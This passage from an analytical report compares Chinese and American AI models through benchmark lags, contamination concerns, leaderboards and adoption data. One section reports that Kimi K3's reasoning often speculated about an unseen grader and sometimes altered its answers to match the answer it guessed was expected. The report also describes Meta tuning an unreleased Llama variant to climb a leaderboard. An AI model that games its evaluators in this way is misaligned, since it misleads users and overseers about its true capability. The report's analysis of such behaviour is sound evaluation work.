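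Across about 110 such measurements, the lag was roughly four to six months on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months on the private ones. The result was almost the same for Chinese models alone, at least from July 2024 onwards.

The obvious explanation is that open-weight developers train on public questions or very similar tasks. Epoch AI similarly says the evidence suggests that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, "plausibly because they more aggressively hillclimb on public benchmarks", meaning that they make repeated small changes to raise their scores. This is plausible but not certain, because the private benchmarks also differ from the public ones in other ways.

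The private and public benchmarks measure different skills. All three benchmarks that the analysis classes as reasoning tests are private, while the public group includes older tests of school mathematics and general knowledge. If Chinese developers are further behind in unfamiliar reasoning than in school mathematics, their lag would be longer on the private benchmarks even if no questions had leaked. A fairer test would keep half of a single benchmark secret and compare each model's scores on the two halves.

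Hosting may also affect the results. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies that promise not to store data. A faulty set-up at one of these companies can make the model worse in ways that are hard to notice, which would mostly lengthen the lag on private tests. For V4 and GLM-5.2, CAISI avoided this problem by running the weights on servers it controlled.

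One American developer could also see some of the private questions. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has 28 of the 48 problems in the benchmark's hardest section, along with their solutions, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Such access could raise a closed model's score and so exaggerate the Chinese models' lag. GPT-5 Pro's results show little sign of this, since it solved five of the 20 problems that OpenAI could not see and only three of the 28 that it could. But this evidence comes from only one model and eight solved problems.

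Missing data is another source of error. Many benchmarks have no results for some important models, so the analysts judged, with help from Claude Opus 4.7, whether a missing model would probably have passed a threshold sooner. The difference of about four months between public and private benchmarks is large enough to take seriously, but how much of it comes from training on the tests is unknown.

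### Why Epoch AI has several lags

Epoch AI has published lags from three to seven months, and commentators often quote them as if they measured the same thing.

| What Epoch AI compared | Period or date | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight and closed models, general capability | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Open-weight and closed models, general capability | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
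| Chinese and American models, general capability | 2023 to about the end of 2025 | 7 months |
| Open-weight and closed models, furniture assembly | September 2026 | about 7 months |
| Open-weight and closed models, cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

The general figures use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI estimates from results on many benchmarks. To calculate the four-month lag, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model on each day and found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. This rule is generous because an open-weight model can count as having caught up while its estimated score is still lower. If its score had to be strictly higher, the lag would be six months. The average gap of 8 points is about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

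Epoch AI's seven-month figure is the average gap between countries, which ranged from 4 to 14 months. Epoch counts models within one ECI point of each other as equal. The gap was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. The best open-weight models in those years included Meta's Llama, which helps explain why open-weight models as a group were closer to the frontier than Chinese models.

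Since then, comparing open-weight models with closed ones has become nearly the same as comparing Chinese models with American ones, because almost all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. This is a problem for the accusation against China in particular. If open-weight models do worse on private tests, it is hard to tell from the data whether that is because they are Chinese, because they are open-weight or because their developers had less money for training.

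The autumn figures in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* cover narrower skills. In cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 led the open-weight models and matched the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. On the furniture test, which uses photographs of partly built IKEA products to measure visual and spatial reasoning, open-weight models lagged closed ones by about seven months.

Kimi K3 had its worst result in research-level mathematics. It scored about 39% on FrontierMath Tier 4, while some OpenAI and Anthropic models scored close to 90%, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. The original Tier 4 had 50 exceptionally difficult problems, and the hardest FrontierMath problems can take a specialist several days, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. OpenAI has access to some of these problems, but that can't explain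 why Anthropic's models did so well. The gap of about 50 points appeared in the same month that commentators estimated that China was weeks behind.

### The developers' own estimates

DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), makes a more modest claim in its text than its benchmark table might suggest. It estimates, based on standard reasoning benchmarks, that the model trails the leading ones by "approximately 3 to 6 months". On DeepSeek's internal test of agentic work, V4 beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 and approached Opus 4.5, which was five months old at the time. DeepSeek's estimate of three to six months is much closer to CAISI's eight months than the two-month figure is. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* treats DeepSeek's estimate as broadly consistent with an American lead of about seven months.

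Both estimates are now old and describe a preview version of V4. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* reported that by the end of July, an updated version of the smaller V4 Flash had overtaken V4 Pro on Artificial Analysis's index.

Z.ai's Tang Jie went further than DeepSeek. Epoch AI quoted him in April as saying that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be "actually widening". Such remarks deserve some weight because Chinese developers have little commercial reason to talk down their own models, though a company short of chips may want its government to know that it is falling behind.

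Whether Tang is right depends on the measure. The 17-benchmark analysis found that the lag had grown on both public and private tests since R1's release in January 2025, and Epoch AI's figure for the general lag rose slightly, from three months to four. In cybersecurity, UK AISI found that the lag had shrunk. GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

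## User reports, public leaderboards and adoption

Tests by CAISI and Epoch AI put the best Chinese models several months behind the best American ones. People who have tried the models on their own work report more varied results.

### Practitioners' own tests

In July 2026 LatchBio, which makes data software for biologists, ran Kimi K3 on its own biology benchmarks 2,544 times. According to LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3*, the model did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on nearly all of them, although its coding scores were close to GPT-5.6's. Opus 4.6 was then about five months old, so the result fits the five-month lag that scaling01 calculated for K3 from Epoch AI's index.

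The team also found that K3's written reasoning repeatedly mentioned a "grader" that would mark the model's work, and included guesses about which answer the grader would accept. The reasoning referred to a grader, a reference solution or the design of the test in about 61% of K3's runs, compared with 28% for Claude Sonnet 5, 10–14% for the GPT-5.6 models and zero for Grok 4.5.

LatchBio then checked whether its own instructions had prompted this. One kind of task in its biosecurity benchmark made it obvious that the model was being tested, while for another kind the team removed every mention of evaluation. K3 wrote about being evaluated in 26% of runs on the first kind and 29% on the second, so it often described a grader that did not exist.

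Sometimes the guess changed the answer. In one run, K3 calculated a top score of 17.49 for a DNA pattern but reported 17.45, the score of a related pattern that it guessed the question's author had in mind. In another, it ran several statistical comparisons to see which reproduced the 20 genes listed in the question.

A habit like this could easily come from reinforcement learning. When an automatic checker decides every reward, a model can get more reward by learning what the checker accepts, as well as by getting better at the task. This is a form of training to the test, and it could make K3 better at tasks that have a checker than at tasks that don't.

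This doesn't mean K3's published scores are inflated. On LatchBio's benchmarks, runs in which a model reasoned about the evaluation tended to score lower than other runs and used about four times as many output tokens. Difficult questions may partly explain this, since they could lead to both longer reasoning and more mistakes. But there is no sign that guessing how answers would be graded raised scores.

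The comparison with American models is also shaky. LatchBio counted these remarks with a keyword search, which can miss unusual wording and count harmless phrases. LatchBio is "fairly confident" that other models also recognise evaluations but write about them less openly. Developers of closed models often show customers only a summary of the model's reasoning, and that summary could omit such remarks.

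Chinese models did better in a private test of security work. *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) used ten scenarios based on real vulnerabilities that Lebovic's team had found and not made public. Z.ai's GLM-5.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus both beat Opus 4.6, which was then about two months old. The newer Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both beat GLM-5.1.

Ten scenarios are too few for a precise ranking, but no model could have memorised the solutions. Qwen 3.5, from the previous generation, did very badly on the same test despite good scores on public benchmarks, which supports the critics. Benchmark scores may therefore overstate the capability of one release from a developer but not the next.

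Users who are unhappy with Qwen, DeepSeek or Kimi tend to complain about long-winded reasoning, slow answers and unreliable work on unfamiliar problems. The first complaint is fair to Kimi. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that the model generated 150 million tokens over a full set of tests, compared with a median of 87 million for similar models. Its speed of 77 tokens per second was only slightly below the average of 81, but longer answers still take more time to finish.

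Franzen reported that Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro amid allegations about paid influencers, so enthusiastic posts about Kimi are weak evidence unless they include results.

### An independent index

Artificial Analysis runs every model itself and combines the results into one index score. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes the current version as a weighted average of nine tests, with knowledge work, coding, science and general ability each counting for a quarter.

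Like CAISI's and Epoch AI's reruns of GPQA Diamond, this guards against false reporting but not contamination or training to the test.

For this reason the firm has been moving to private tests. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) doubled the weight of tests with private questions or answers to 40% of the index "to prevent gaming" by developers in general. It raised the share to 60% in version 5, introduced on 27 October (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

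K3.1 Pro did much worse on the new version. Days earlier it had been fourth on the old index with 55 points. On version 5 it scored 46, while Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, GPT-6 Astra had 57 and GPT-6.1 Sol had 55. The gap between the best open-weight model and the leader grew from 3 points to 12.

It is tempting to conclude that the private tests exposed inflated scores. But multiplying the difference on each test by its weight shows where the 12 points came from:

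| Test | Questions | Weight | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5.5 | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | public | 15% | 34% | 59% | 3.8 points |
| HLE-Diamond (expert questions) | public | 10% | 37% | 68% | 3.1 points |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | private | 15% | 28% or less | 46% | 2.7 points or more |
| CritPt v2, hard subset (physics) | private | 10% | 45% | 61% | 1.6 points |

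The two public tests account for nearly 7 of the 12 points. If their questions had leaked to Moonshot, K3.1 Pro should have done better on them, not worse. Much of the wider gap therefore comes from harder tests of science and expert knowledge, whether their questions are public or private.

The science result also helps check whether Moonshot reported its scores honestly. Artificial Analysis's scores for K3.1 Pro and Opus 5.5 are each about four points lower than in Moonshot's own comparison, so the gap between the two models is 25 points in both.

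Critics have better evidence from coding. K3.1 Pro had the highest score of any model, 67%, on the public benchmark Terminal-Bench 4.0. Cognition, a coding company, launched a private test, FrontierCode 2.0, on the same day as the new index. The best open-weight model on it, from DeepSeek, scored 28%, so K3.1 Pro scored no higher.

The two tests also measure different things. On Terminal-Bench, an answer passes if it satisfies automatic tests. FrontierCode measures whether a software project's maintainers would accept the change, using both automatic tests and a language model's judgement of the code. A model trained mainly on tasks with automatic checks might do well on Terminal-Bench and poorly on FrontierCode without having seen any leaked questions. That would fit LatchBio's observations of K3, but it remains a guess.

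Another odd result involves Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a public set of expert-level questions. K3.1 Pro scored 52% on it and Opus 5.5 scored 61%. On HLE-Diamond, a refined selection of 1,000 of those questions, K3.1 Pro fell to 37% and Opus 5.5 rose to 68%.

The innocent explanation is that the mix of questions changed. Half of HLE-Diamond tests knowledge, and K3.1 Pro may be weaker than Opus on knowledge questions. A leak could produce the same pattern if the selection left out questions whose official answers were wrong. Removing those questions would lower the score of a model that had memorised the wrong answers and raise the score of one that had worked out the right ones. Comparing the models' answers to the discarded questions could help show which explanation is correct.

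The best evidence in Moonshot's favour comes from AA-Briefcase, a private test of office work in which a model receives thousands of files from a realistic project and must produce spreadsheets, presentations and similar documents. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that K3 came second in July with a rating of 1,543, behind Claude Fable 5 (1,574) but ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol (1,501) and Opus 4.8 (1,347). K3 met 51% of the marking criteria, compared with 56% for Fable 5 and about 42% for Sol.

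Artificial Analysis had kept the whole test private, so memorised answers can't explain K3's result. Moonshot may have trained K3 on similar office tasks, but that would probably have made it more useful in offices too. K3 averaged nearly an hour per task and cost more to run than Opus 4.8. By early September, four newer American models held the top places on the test.

### Rankings by vote

Arena ranks models by people's preferences. In its usual format, a visitor types a request, sees the responses of two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. If model A has rating *R*ₐ and model B has rating *R*ᵦ, the expected share of votes for A is

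1 / (1 + 10^((*R*ᵦ − *R*ₐ)/400))

In July K3 became the first Chinese model to lead Arena's ranking for frontend coding, the building of the visible part of websites and apps. The Decoder reported ratings of 1,679 for K3, 1,631 for Fable 5 and 1,618 for GPT-5.6 Sol. By the formula above, a 48-point lead means that voters would prefer K3 to Fable 5 in about 57% of direct comparisons, excluding ties.

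Visitors bring their own requests, so there is no answer key to leak or memorise. But people vote for what they like. This is reasonable for a web page, where appearance matters. In ordinary conversation, a confident and friendly answer can win despite an error the voter doesn't notice, so a developer can climb the ranking by tuning a model's style.

The best-known example of a company tuning an open-weight model for a leaderboard comes from Meta, an American company. In April 2025, Meta advertised that an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick had reached second place on Arena, then called LMArena. Meta had tuned this version for conversation, and it was not the version that the public could download. The downloadable version ranked far lower when Arena tested it. Arena tightened its rules and said that Meta should have made the difference clearer.

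### What developers use and pay for

Defenders of Chinese models often point to OpenRouter, a service that lets developers send requests to hundreds of models from different companies. In the week to 22 November 2026 it handled 210 trillion tokens, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*. The nine most-used models included six Chinese models, which processed 111 trillion tokens (53%), and three American models, which processed 19 trillion (9%). The other 38% went to models outside the top nine, so these figures are not national market shares.

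Sceptics can no longer point to low usage among developers as a reason to doubt that Chinese models are as good as their scores. That was a fair objection a year earlier, when only one Chinese model, MiniMax M2, was in the top nine.

But most of this use involves small, cheap models rather than the flagships whose scores are in dispute. Two versions of DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash processed about 80 trillion tokens, nearly three-quarters of the total for Chinese models in the top nine. The more popular version, V4.1-Flash-1017, scored 32 on the new Artificial Analysis index, 26 points behind the leader and four behind Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's cheaper models. Developers still use it more than any other model on OpenRouter, so a model can be heavily used despite a large gap in general capability.

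V4.1-Flash-1017 did, however, come second on Artificial Analysis's separate cybersecurity index, completing 57% of the tasks, as 박 reported in *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* (2026).

Spending is better evidence about the flagships than token counts are. The largest category of spending on OpenRouter is writing software to a specification or plan, and Opus 5.5 received 22% of that spending. K3.1 Pro came second with 10.1%, according to *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* (陈, 2026). K3.1 Pro costs half as much per token, so if developers used the two models with a similar mix of input and output, they bought about nine-tenths as many tokens from K3.1 Pro as from Opus 5.5. Some of those tokens reflect Kimi's wordiness, but developers were paying for it to do real programming when they could easily have switched to another model.

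OpenRouter's customers are not typical. Its figures leave out requests sent directly to a model's developer, use through the big cloud platforms, consumer apps and models that companies run on their own servers. They therefore miss many OpenAI and Anthropic customers, as well as every company that downloads Qwen and runs it privately. OpenRouter makes it easy to switch models, so the people who choose it probably care more than most about price.

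### Downloads and named companies

Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads over the preceding year on the leading site for open models, according to a congressional report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Downloads are free, and counting them doesn't show how much the models are used afterwards. Adapted versions are slightly better evidence of use, because someone has worked on them. Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, counted more than 113,000 models derived from Qwen, according to Counterpoint Research's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 shockwave* (2026).

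The congressional report came out on 20 November. The Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's China committee wanted to warn against dependence on Chinese AI, which gave them a reason to stress how far it had spread. But they drew on documents and briefings from the three companies they studied, and IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) gives some of the details:

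| Company | Use of Chinese models |
|---|---|
| Airbnb | Customised Qwen models handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls a day |
| DoorDash | 25 Chinese model families in use, each with computing and operating costs of at least $5,000 |
| Anysphere, maker of the coding tool Cursor | Built its flagship model, Composer 2, on a base model from Moonshot |

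Companies have several reasons besides ability to choose such models, most obviously price. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, said cheaper models are good enough for many routine jobs and can cost up to 50 times less than leading ones.

A company that downloads a model's weights can adapt the model to its own data, choose where to run it and depend less on one supplier. Airbnb runs its Qwen models on servers in the United States, which the committees said substantially reduces the risk of sending user data directly to China. There are few strong American open-weight models. In the ranking that the committees consulted, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. Choosing Qwen over a weaker American open-weight model does not imply that Qwen is close to Claude or GPT.

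Still, companies don't keep using a model for thousands of customer conversations a day if it regularly fails. DoorDash told the committees that replacing one Chinese model built into a larger system could take six months, but that it could switch models for most other uses almost immediately. The difficulty of switching therefore doesn't explain why it keeps using Chinese models for those other uses, and they evidently do the work well enough. But customer support and summaries are not the hardest tasks, and a model eight months behind the leaders might do them just as well.

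Anysphere's choice is stronger evidence, because professional programmers quickly notice a poor coding model. They also could not have chosen Composer 2 for its Chinese origins, which became public only after an independent developer discovered that it was built on a Moonshot model. Some of the product's quality comes from Anysphere's own work on that base model, but a company whose business depends on good code judged it a suitable place to start.
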